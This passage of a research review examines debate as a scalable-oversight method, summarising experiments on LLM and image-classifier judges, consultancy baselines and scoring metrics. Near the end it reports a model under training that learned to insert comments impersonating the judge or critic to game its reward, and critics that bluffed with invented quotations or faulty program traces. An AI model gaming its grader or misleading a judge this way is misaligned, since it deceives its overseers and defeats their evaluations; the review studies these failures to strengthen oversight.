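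The debates also lacked the structure that the proofs depend on. The debaters wrote free text and did not have to divide a claim into subclaims or commit to a calculation before their opponent chose a step to attack. Khan and colleagues point out that in the original proposal the judge decides only one component of the dispute, whereas their judges read the whole transcript. Three rounds would also have allowed little division, since halving a 1,000-step solution three times leaves 125 steps. Cross-examination needs only one challenge, but the debater would first have to write out the steps, and 1,000 steps would not fit in 150 words.

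Some debaters did something similar without a rule requiring it. In the logic transcripts, for example, a debater picks out the one false statement in a chain. But the debaters were not trained to do this, and the logic task did not require them to search a long argument for the error.

These null results are evidence against the simpler hope that prompting existing models to debate would be enough to help a weaker judge with any hard question. They are much weaker evidence on whether debate can let a judge check a long argument with little work, because none of the experiments compared short and long versions of the same problem.

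## Judges who can see the whole task

Debate can't help a judge much with a three-step arithmetic problem. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used harder problems, which weak judges often can't solve. The judge sees the problem and a stronger model's solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

The problems come in three kinds. CodeContests+ is a collection of competitive programming problems, each solved by writing a program that passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June, Elasky and colleagues added olympiad mathematics problems with a single final answer.

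Each debating model had a weaker judge from the same family. The gap between the two was largest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. On the programming problems, the strongest Qwen debater solved 74 percent and its judge 65 percent.

In a debate, the proposer writes a solution. The critic reads it, reasons about it, and states whether it agrees and why. Two rounds of speeches follow, in which both write at the same time and neither may change position. Elasky and colleagues compare this full debate with three other formats. In opening-only debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In open consultancy, only the proposer speaks. In the third format, the judge sees only the solution.

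### Five gains and three nulls

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, because consultancy makes judges accept too much and plain accuracy can hide this. The F1 score for the class "correct" is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it accepts, and $FN$ the number of correct ones it rejects. The F1 score for the class "incorrect" counts rejections of wrong solutions in the same way. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60.8 percent of the solutions are right and a judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 60.8 percent, but its F1 is 0.76 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

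In the table, the numbers after the Qwen and gpt-oss names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Opening-only debate | Open consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
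| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beats open consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are the smaller Qwen pair on both tasks and gpt-oss on code. (Elasky and colleagues' summary counts five gains and two nulls among the eight.) The nulls on code don't prove that debate has no effect there, but Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points. These results are much better for debate than those of Kenton and colleagues, who found little or no benefit on visible tasks.

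Most of debate's gain over consultancy comes from rejecting wrong solutions, which is the more useful improvement for training. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong solution 13.3 percent of the time when it saw the solution alone, and 18.3 percent after a consultancy. The consultant's explanation did help it recognize correct solutions, cutting wrong rejections from 10.8 percent to 0.8 percent. In debate, wrong acceptances fell to 8.3 percent and wrong rejections to zero.

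Extra computing power doesn't explain the gain, at least on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second independent consultant, the judge's macro-F1 hardly changed for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Debate has less of an advantage over showing the judge the solution alone. It is clearly ahead on the puzzles and for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 5 points ahead for that pair on mathematics, but it is level or behind in the remaining four rows. One of the five gains over consultancy, gpt-oss on mathematics, arises because consultancy lowered the judge's score by 7 points. That judge scores 0.750 with the solution alone and 0.746 after a debate.

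Consultancy also lowered the scores of all three mathematics pairs, by 7 to 11 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude from their transcripts that a full consultancy persuades less capable judges to agree much more often than a debate or a bare solution does. A protocol that only undoes this damage is no use to a developer who would never let the model argue for its own answer. For such a developer, debate adds 5 points on mathematics with one pair and nothing with the other two.

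The mathematics results also have a labeling problem. A month before adding these results, Elasky and colleagues had argued that problems graded by their final answer are a poor test of debate. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number but assumed without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible. A critic who objected to this gap would have been right about the argument but graded as wrong, because the final answer was correct.

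### A critic who is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The next table gives the evidence for the five pairs in the May paper. The critic's macro-F1 is calculated here from its reported error rates. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program or rederiving a puzzle's rule.

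| Debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge, solution alone | Judge, opening-only debate | Judge checks, solution alone | Judge checks, opening-only debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
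| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

In the three pairs that gain, the critic is much better than the judge, and the judge nearly always checks. In the other two, the critic is no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stops checking once it has a critique.

Since both parts of the condition hold or fail together in all five pairs, the experiment can't show whether either part alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs don't establish a law. The checking rates also come from a single reviewer, Claude Opus, which filled out a questionnaire with no human spot checks. Some of the judges it graded were from its own model family. A fall from 67 to 16 percent is probably too large to be an artifact of this grading, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

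The first part of the condition also follows almost by arithmetic. After a debate, the judges that gained were about as accurate as their critics. If a judge ends up as accurate as its critic, debate will help exactly when the critic was more accurate than the judge beforehand.

Another experiment on code supports this reading. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts of the larger Qwen pair and replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had debated. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when it saw only the solution, but stayed at about 0.84 with debate, close to the critic's 0.86. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to 3.

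Debate's advantage also shrank when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to construct its own test of the program. In some full debates, the judge constructed faulty tests and rejected programs that both debaters had accepted, so they tried removing these instructions. Unexpectedly, this helped mainly in consultancy, where the smaller judge improved by 8 points, compared with about 1 in debate. That halved debate's advantage to 7 points, which they now treat as the better estimate for this pair. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 2 points and no longer statistically significant. They didn't repeat the check on the puzzles, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also depend on the prompt.

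If the gain comes mostly from the judge's own checking, a mistaken critic should do limited harm. Elasky and colleagues compared the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would have done worse anyway, so copying the critic does not explain all of the drop. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

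This is compatible with the checking rates of 97 percent and above, because those rates cover only verdicts that turned out right, and a judge can trace a program at length and still go along with the critic. The errors on code also suggest that the judge went along with the critic. The larger Qwen critic objected to a correct program in 3.5 percent of cases, and the judge rejected a correct program in 3.4 percent. An ideal judge would have sided with the proposer in such cases, because the proposer was honest.

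The theorems don't require the critic to be more accurate than the judge overall. Even if a critic is right only half the time, a careful judge can use its correct objections and ignore the rest, as long as the correct ones come with something the judge can check. The condition of Elasky and colleagues therefore describes judges who rely more on the critic's opinion than the judges in the theorems do.

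### A failing input

In one of the programming problems, the task is to find a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or to answer "No" if none exists. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, but the proposer's program ruled out only sums below $n$. When the Qwen judge saw the program alone, it retraced the sample inputs, added an easy case and accepted the program.

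In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum is $2n-1$. The judge rederived this and then made up a test that neither debater had used, with $n = 3$ and $s = 3$. Three nodes give a sum of at least $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, so the answer should be "No", but the program prints a tree, so the judge rejected it. Debate worked here as Irving and colleagues hoped, because the judge could confirm a flaw that it couldn't find itself.

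In one gpt-oss debate, the judge didn't check the disputed program, which is three lines long. For the input 0, the program prints 4 instead of the correct output, 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said that the program prints 0. The judge then described a special case for 0 that the program doesn't contain, said that the program prints 1, and accepted it with 99 percent confidence.

A failing input resembles the wrong gate that Bob points to in the circuit debate. A program may have billions of possible inputs, and the critic reduces the dispute to one of them. In the circuit debate the judge then reads only three more bits, but for a program the judge still has to work out what it prints and what it should print, and either calculation may be long.

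*debate with self play best of n optimization* gives an example where even the critic got this wrong. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every node of a tree. The proposer guessed a formula from the one sample in the problem statement. The critic tested the formula on a tree with a center and two neighbors, where it gives 6, and said the correct answer was 4. The judge, which had to answer in a single word, gave the program zero chance of being right.

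The program is indeed wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbor and one step back to the center. From there, it has a 50 percent chance of reaching the other neighbor on each try, and each failure adds two steps, so it needs three more steps on average. The judge reached the right verdict from a false calculation. If the formula had given 5, the same critique would have been just as convincing, and the verdict would have been wrong.

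Running the program would show the judge what it prints, but not what it should print. In a protocol closer to the theorems, the proposer would write out the program's run on the disputed input line by line, and the critic would name the first wrong line. Elasky and colleagues' debaters wrote free text, and some critics invented faulty traces of correct programs. Critics objected to 3 to 11 percent of correct solutions on code but less than 2 percent on the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy a false claim is to expose. Anyone can check a false rule against several example grids, but a false trace looks plausible to a judge who isn't running the program.

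### Why rebuttals added nothing

Full debate did no better than opening-only debate. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 94 to 99 percent of problems. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after one independent critique. For the larger Qwen pair on code, this costs about 2 cents per problem instead of 6.

These debates don't show that further rounds are useless in general, because the critic was free to agree and did so in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the pair. When the critic agrees with a correct solution, there is nothing to rebut. Agreement with a wrong one leaves nobody arguing for the truth, and extra speeches won't help because the critic isn't allowed to change its position.

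The proposer's reply can correct the verdict only if the critic has objected to a correct solution. This happened on one puzzle out of 120 with Gemini, on two with Opus, and on 3.5 percent of the programming problems with the larger Qwen pair. The extra rounds could therefore have improved the results very little, even with a perfect proposer and judge.

The smaller Qwen pair is the exception, because its critic wrongly objected in 10.7 percent of cases. The proposer's replies made this judge more likely to accept programs, whether they were correct or not. It rejected correct programs 11.4 percent of the time without rebuttals and 7.5 percent with them. But it also accepted wrong programs more often, 11.1 percent of the time without rebuttals and 14.9 percent with them, so the two changes canceled out.

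The tasks also need few rounds, because the critic needs only one message to name an input on which a program fails. The theoretical argument for many rounds applies to questions where each reply opens a new dispute, as in Go. Whether a program fails on a given input is rarely such a question if the judge can work out the result.

A critic that isn't free to agree raises more objections that need answers. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, the prompt forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked even correct solutions. The experimenters had a model write many solutions to each problem and favored those that the judge rated highly after the debate. Letting the proposer reply to the critic made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the puzzles above, but less accurate on proofs written in Lean. The main experiment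 had only 28 problems, so this is suggestive at best, but two of the three results are what one would expect if rebuttals matter mainly when there are false objections to answer.

### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, lead author on the 2023 experiments with science fiction stories, raised two objections in a comment on the post by Elasky and colleagues. One is that macro-F1 may favor debate. Suppose half the solutions are right, and two judges guess at random, one accepting half of them and the other 90 percent. Both are right 50 percent of the time, but the judge that accepts half has the higher macro-F1. Consultancy pushes judges toward accepting, so it could score worse than debate even if the judge learned equally little from both.

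Michael gave the two scores as 0.5 and 0.18, but they are 0.50 and about 0.40 by the definition of macro-F1. The bias he describes is real but smaller than it would be with his figures.

Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Its judge accepted 79.0 percent of solutions after debates and 86.4 percent after consultancies. Judges that accepted solutions at random at these rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in acceptance rates therefore accounts for about 1 point of a 14-point gain.

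They also recalculated all eight comparisons with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts plus the share of wrong ones it rejects, minus 1. A judge that guesses at random scores zero, however often it accepts. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, carries the same information. The table shows the advantage of full debate over open consultancy on three measures, in percentage points.

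| Task | Debater / judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +15.8 | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.1 | +14.3 | +7.6 |
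| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The same five gains are statistically significant on all three measures, so Michael's objection doesn't overturn the main result, though it does matter for the size of one gain. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, macro-F1 improved by 15.5 points but accuracy improved by only 2.5. This is probably because the judge accepted nearly every solution after a consultancy, and the F1 score for "incorrect" rises steeply once such a judge starts rejecting even a few wrong solutions.

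Michael also objects that this isn't adversarial debate. The critic may agree, and its prompt describes the exercise as collaborative, so the critic seemed to him more like "a scaffolded grader" (a grader with extra machinery around it). He thinks research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues accept the description, and chose the format to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. In their version, the debaters gain or lose at each other's expense only when they disagree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong solution. They plan to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one.

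No critic in these experiments was trying to deceive the judge, so they don't test the theorems' claim that an honest debater can win against a dishonest one. The collaborative version may well be the right test for a developer who wants better grades from models that are trying to help. The recall figures give the closest available hint of how judges would do against a deceptive critic. If judges follow honest mistakes about half the time, they are unlikely to do better when a critic chooses its false objections to be convincing.

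Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and remove the contest between the models. Two expert models start with different answers to a very hard exam question, and one of the answers is right. In ordinary debate, each must defend its answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, they look for the exact point on which they differ, called the crux, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then decides. Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method. With debate they were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

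When the experts agree, the judge has little to do except accept their answer, so its accuracy mostly depends on theirs. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason reliably and follow instructions, and they consider both methods vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their result is good evidence that forcing capable, honest models to defend wrong answers wastes what they know, but they didn't test whether a judge could catch a lie.

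### Choosing the best of four speeches

In February 2026, a few months before these results, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with weaker models. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles and a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming tasks. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any speeches worked at least as well as either protocol.

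Judges did worst when two proposers debated and both of their programs were wrong. On the coding tasks, the GPT-5 judge was right in 11 percent of these cases after a debate and 62 percent after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation was that two confident opponents who answer each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right.

Faulty tests were part of the problem. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. From January 1 to January 10 this makes ten entries, and both debaters wrote programs that produced ten. The correct number according to the test was nine, so a judge who accepted the programs was marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues later found such problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks and attributed the judges' apparent credulity mainly to them. Debate also mostly failed to help on the puzzles, which did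 not have this problem.

Debate's one win came after Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters write four versions of each speech and keep the one with the highest score. On the puzzles, with one proposer and a critic, the GPT-5 judge's accuracy rose from 72.6 to 80.1 percent in debate and fell from 78.0 to 75.0 percent in consultancy. Selection thus favored debate by 10.5 points, and by 8.8 points with the Qwen models. On the coding tasks, it favored consultancy by about 2 points with both GPT-5 and Qwen.

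Selection helped only on the puzzles, perhaps because the GPT-5 debaters already solved most of the coding tasks, which left little to argue about. This result fits the idea that a better-played debate is more informative when the task is hard, but the solutions stayed the same throughout, so it shows only that the arguments improved. The later experiments changed the models, benchmarks and scoring together, so we can't tell which change turned a mostly negative result into a mostly positive one.

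### Judges from other model families

In all of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge and debaters come from the same model family, or nearly so. A reader of their post pointed out that related models may understand each other's arguments better but may also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect more likely and promised to test pairs from different families.

The closest later test on similar tasks is *debate with self play best of n optimization*, published in July. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 debated, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models judged. Adding a critic generally led the judge to favor more accurate solutions. This held across several combinations of model families, so the benefit doesn't depend on the judge being closely related to the debaters. For Sonnet, adding a critic helped more on code and puzzles than giving the proposer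 the same amount of extra text to think in, but it helped less on Lean proofs. The experiment doesn't replicate the main comparison, because it had no consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution, and it measured the accuracy of the selected solutions, not of the judge's verdicts.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tests a judge from a different model family than the debaters. Its questions are about little-known scientific and technological developments, so they require knowledge more than reasoning. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims. GPT-5.2 judged 84.9 percent of the claims correctly before the debates and 90.4 percent afterward. Claude Sonnet 4, from the debaters' own family, fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Human judges gained the most from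 debate, rising from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but consultancy didn't help them.

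## Judges trained on debates

The model judges in these experiments were not trained to judge debates, so debate may have beaten consultancy only because an opponent makes such a judge's mistakes harder to exploit. Experimenters can test this by training the judge until it has few mistakes left to exploit and checking whether debate still wins. This takes a lot of compute with language models but little with small images.

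### Six pixels of a digit

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network to name a digit from a few random nonzero pixels, then used it as the judge without further training. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a nonzero pixel until the judge had seen four or six. The judge gave each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

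A search program plays the debaters, choosing each move after testing 10,000 continuations against the judge. It tries all nine possible lies for every image, and the liar wins if any of them works.

The judge identifies the right digit 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels. When the six pixels come from a debate, the honest debater wins 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding rates are 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

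Most of the four-pixel gain depends on the liar having to name a digit in advance, which prevents the liar from switching to another digit as the debaters reveal pixels. If the liar instead wins whenever the judge's top digit is wrong, the honest debater wins only 59.7 percent of the time with four pixels and 74.4 percent with six.

The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. For example, the judge was easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. The honest debater could have refuted this by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only nonzero pixels.

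Random pixels are a weak baseline because an AI that sees the whole image can pick more informative ones with or without an opponent. The experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that honesty usually beats lying in this game, but it doesn't show that the judge needed two debaters, because they didn't test consultancy.

### Adding a consultant

An image study from August 2026 added the missing control. It used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photos of animals and vehicles), each in original and "whitened" versions. Whitening gives all ten classes the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

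The experimenters divide each image into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. In both protocols, Alice may name any class, so the consultancy is open. In consultancy, she chooses all four cells. In debate, she chooses two, and Bob chooses the other two to make her class look wrong. They take turns choosing either two cells at a time, for two turns in total, or one at a time, for four.

The study measures how often Alice names the right class (selection accuracy) and how often the judge's own top class is right (judge accuracy). Selection accuracy matters more if the trained model will later answer questions without a debate.

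A protocol can make Alice's answers more accurate while making the judge less accurate. On the original MNIST images, with a fixed judge and the strongest possible players, Alice names the right digit 95.3 percent of the time in two-turn debate and 90.4 percent in consultancy. But the judge is right only 88.8 percent of the time after debates, compared with 90.4 percent after consultancies, so consultancy would look better if judge accuracy were the only measure. Bob makes false claims harder to defend, but the cells he picks also make it harder for the judge to recognize true ones.

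### A fixed judge that can be fooled

The study's fixed judge learned from random cells and never adapts to the players. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, few enough for a program to search them all. Let $p(c \mid m)$ be the probability that the judge gives class $c$ after seeing the selection $m$. The strongest consultant picks the class and cells that achieve

$$\max_{c,\,m}\; p(c \mid m)$$

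In two-turn debate, Alice picks a class and two cells $a$, knowing that Bob will answer with the two cells $b$ that hurt her most:

$$\max_{c,\,a}\; \min_{b}\; p(c \mid a, b)$$

This is the "there is ... such that, for every ..." pattern that takes debate a step above NP.

The experimenters also weakened the players with quantilization, in which a player ranks its options and picks one at random from the top $k$. When $k$ is 1, the player makes its best move. When $k$ includes every option, the cells are random, and Alice names the class with the highest average probability over all selections. On MNIST, Alice names the right digit this way 93.5 percent of the time, while the judge is right 60.6 percent of the time from one random selection.

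The table gives selection accuracy in percent. The last column uses the strength and number of turns most favorable to debate, with Alice and Bob equally strong.

| Images | Average over all selections | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength | Debate, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 95.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
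| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |

Consultancy gets worse as the consultant gets stronger. Selection accuracy falls by 3.1 to 22.8 points from the weakest consultant to the strongest, depending on the images. For 99.7 percent of whitened MNIST images, some selection convinces the judge of the right digit. But for 28 percent of the images, another selection makes the judge even more confident in a wrong digit, and the strongest consultant finds it. In the terms of the theorems, this judge has good completeness but poor soundness.

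Debate's performance stays roughly level as both players get stronger. Bob has 561 possible replies to Alice's two cells, so a false class doesn't hold up if it looks right in only one unusual combination. At full strength, debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

But even at its best strength, debate beats the average over random evidence by at most 2.87 points, and by less than 1 point in four of the six cases. A developer could do nearly as well by showing the judge random cells many times and averaging the answers. A network that sees whole images gets 97 percent on whitened FashionMNIST, so debate misses most of the possible gain. The experimenters conclude that when the judge is fixed, the opponent mostly keeps Alice from exploiting the rare selections that fool the judge.

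### When the judge learns the game

The study then trained judges on the games. After each batch of images, it updated the judge using the correct classes, and the players chose their best moves against the updated judge. Irving and colleagues had rejected joint training as "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes that someone knows the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption. The later study used joint training to bring the judge closer to the error-free judge in the theorems, not as a proposal for a practical protocol.

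The next table shows selection accuracy for trained judges who see which class Alice named. The ranges cover three scoring rules, which differ in whether and when Bob must name a class of his own.

| Protocol | MNIST | FashionMNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Two-turn debate | 93.4–94.1 | 75.4–76.2 |
| Four-turn debate | 88.3–88.9 | 65.5–67.5 |

No version of debate meaningfully beats consultancy; the largest advantage in the table is 0.8 points. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10, debate was about 1 point ahead, a difference the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant.

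These judges mostly learned to accept Alice's answer, and their accuracy is almost identical to hers in every version. They can't accept every answer, because then she could name any class and still get a high score. Training on the right answers teaches the judge to lower her score when the cells show that her answer is wrong, which keeps her fairly honest without Bob.

With a trained judge, letting the consultant search more selections also no longer lowered accuracy. In a later run on whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy's accuracy rose from 73.6 to 76.6 percent when the consultant could choose from 1,296 random selections instead of 324. This supports the view that training removed much of what a consultant could exploit. However, 1,296 selections are only 2.2 percent of the total, and the strongest consultant against the fixed judge searched all of them. A full search might still find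 selections that fool a trained judge, so the limited search may account for some of consultancy's recovery.

The limited search may also explain why four turns did worse than two in all but one comparison, a result the experimenters could not clearly explain. In four-turn games, each player considered only six cells per turn, and the program examined 0.09 percent of the possible games, compared with 0.37 percent for two turns. When the program searched every game against the fixed judge, two-turn and four-turn debate were within 0.4 points of each other on all six kinds of images. The poor four-turn results are therefore little evidence against longer debates.

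To test whether the judges used the structure of the debate, the experimenters trained other judges on the same kind of games without showing them which player had revealed each cell. Hiding this made little difference when the judge could see Alice's class, but it lowered accuracy when the judge couldn't. On MNIST, judges trained on games in which Bob only attacks were right 92.3 percent of the time after two turns when they could tell the players apart, and 87.0 percent when they couldn't. After four turns, they were right 85.2 and 73.7 percent of the time. A small network can therefore learn to take into account that an opponent chose some of its evidence, though it may have used this only to work out which class Alice was defending.

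One scoring rule failed because it let both debaters name the same class, as the original game does. If Bob names a class right after Alice and hers is too strong to beat, his best move is to name the same one. Neither player then gains anything from revealing useful cells. In two-turn games, Alice still named the right digit about 94 percent of the time, but judges who couldn't see her class were right only 58 percent of the time, no better than with random cells. Letting Bob name his class only after all four cells are visible fixes this, because he can't remove the incentive to reveal useful cells before they are chosen.

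### Arguments for a judge who lacks computation

The players in this game can show evidence but can't argue about it. The experimenters point out that a judge with unlimited computation wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out from the revealed cells what each side would say. They suggest that arguments help most when the judge lacks computation rather than evidence. That suggestion fits the reading experiments of Khan and colleagues, in which quotations alone worked best, and the case Elasky and colleagues describe, in which the judge had the whole program but needed a critic to see what was wrong with it.

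A small image network can do little computation, so arguments might help it too. To test this, the experimenters let each player attach one bit to every cell it revealed. The bits started with no meaning and could acquire one only during training. If the judge learned to use them, the players would be doing some of its computation.

Adding the bits to the protocols changed judge accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. The players used the bits, and the judges responded to them. But in debates, Alice's bits mostly repeated the class she had named, which the judge could already see, and added almost no information about the right answer.

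This null result is weak evidence about arguments in general. Four bits allow only 16 different messages, too few to identify one of the 36 cells. An argument such as "The patch in the corner is an ear, not a collar" needs a far richer language, with meanings that both sides know beforehand. The experimenters also acknowledge that training may have missed a useful code.

### What a picture game can test

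The theorems apply to claims that can be split into smaller claims until the judge can settle one of them. A picture of a coat has no such structure that these players can use. Alice can't state that the left sleeve is visible and have Bob dispute it, so the debate never narrows to a point the judge can check. The theorems would therefore lead us to expect no advantage from debate here, and this result isn't evidence against them on tasks that can be divided.

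The opponent also uses half of the evidence, so Alice has two cells to support her class in a debate, while a consultant has four. The experimenters defend the equal budget by arguing that a good protocol should do better with the same information, and they propose a version with three cells for Alice and one for Bob. Two-turn debate did about as well as consultancy even though Alice had half as many cells, which is a small point in debate's favor.

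Random evidence is also unusually informative in these images. Most parts of most pictures point to the right class, so the average over many random selections was hard to beat. If a judge had to answer a question about a novel from random lines, the same averaging would hardly beat guessing. On a task where random evidence is useless, adding an opponent who limits exploitation could improve on that baseline by much more than 2.87 points.

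The study's judges are small networks of a standard design, and the experimenters don't rule out that larger ones, judging more complex images, would make better use of debates. But the fixed-judge results show how easily an experiment can exaggerate the benefit of debate. With the same images and players, debate's advantage of up to 23 points over consultancy arose almost entirely because the judge had not been trained to account for the players choosing its evidence.

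### Language models and a fixed judge

Training language models against a fixed judge produces a similar pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

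With a critic, this behavior didn't appear, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, which may partly explain the delay in exploitation. But accuracy under debate leveled off by about 40 percent of the way through training and then held, so slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

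The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the mechanism in the theorems, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks a detailed explanation. Only the final answer counted, so finding a false step did not settle the question, and the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

The clearest evidence that arguments can replace computation came from a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. It judged best when it saw both the critique and the solver's reply, less well with the critique alone, and worst with neither. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from the reply. However, the critic facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed, often with invented quotations, so the reply probably helped partly by answering false objections.

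Bob can't bluff in the image game because the cells are real, but he can bluff in a debate conducted in words, and he may exploit the judge as Alice does. Before the experimenters limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. The experimenters think critics will exploit judges unless the rules restrain them.

It is still unclear how well the opponent must play. In *debate with self play best of n optimization*, selecting the programs that a fixed judge scored highest made them less accurate, and adding an opposing critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques produced no measurable further gain. A prompted critic was thus enough in that experiment, although the theorems assume best play on both sides. But in preliminary runs for the Gemini experiment, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver worked no better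 than having no critic. The results may differ because of the amount of optimization, since a model in long training has time to learn how to get past a fixed critic.

### Training language models to judge

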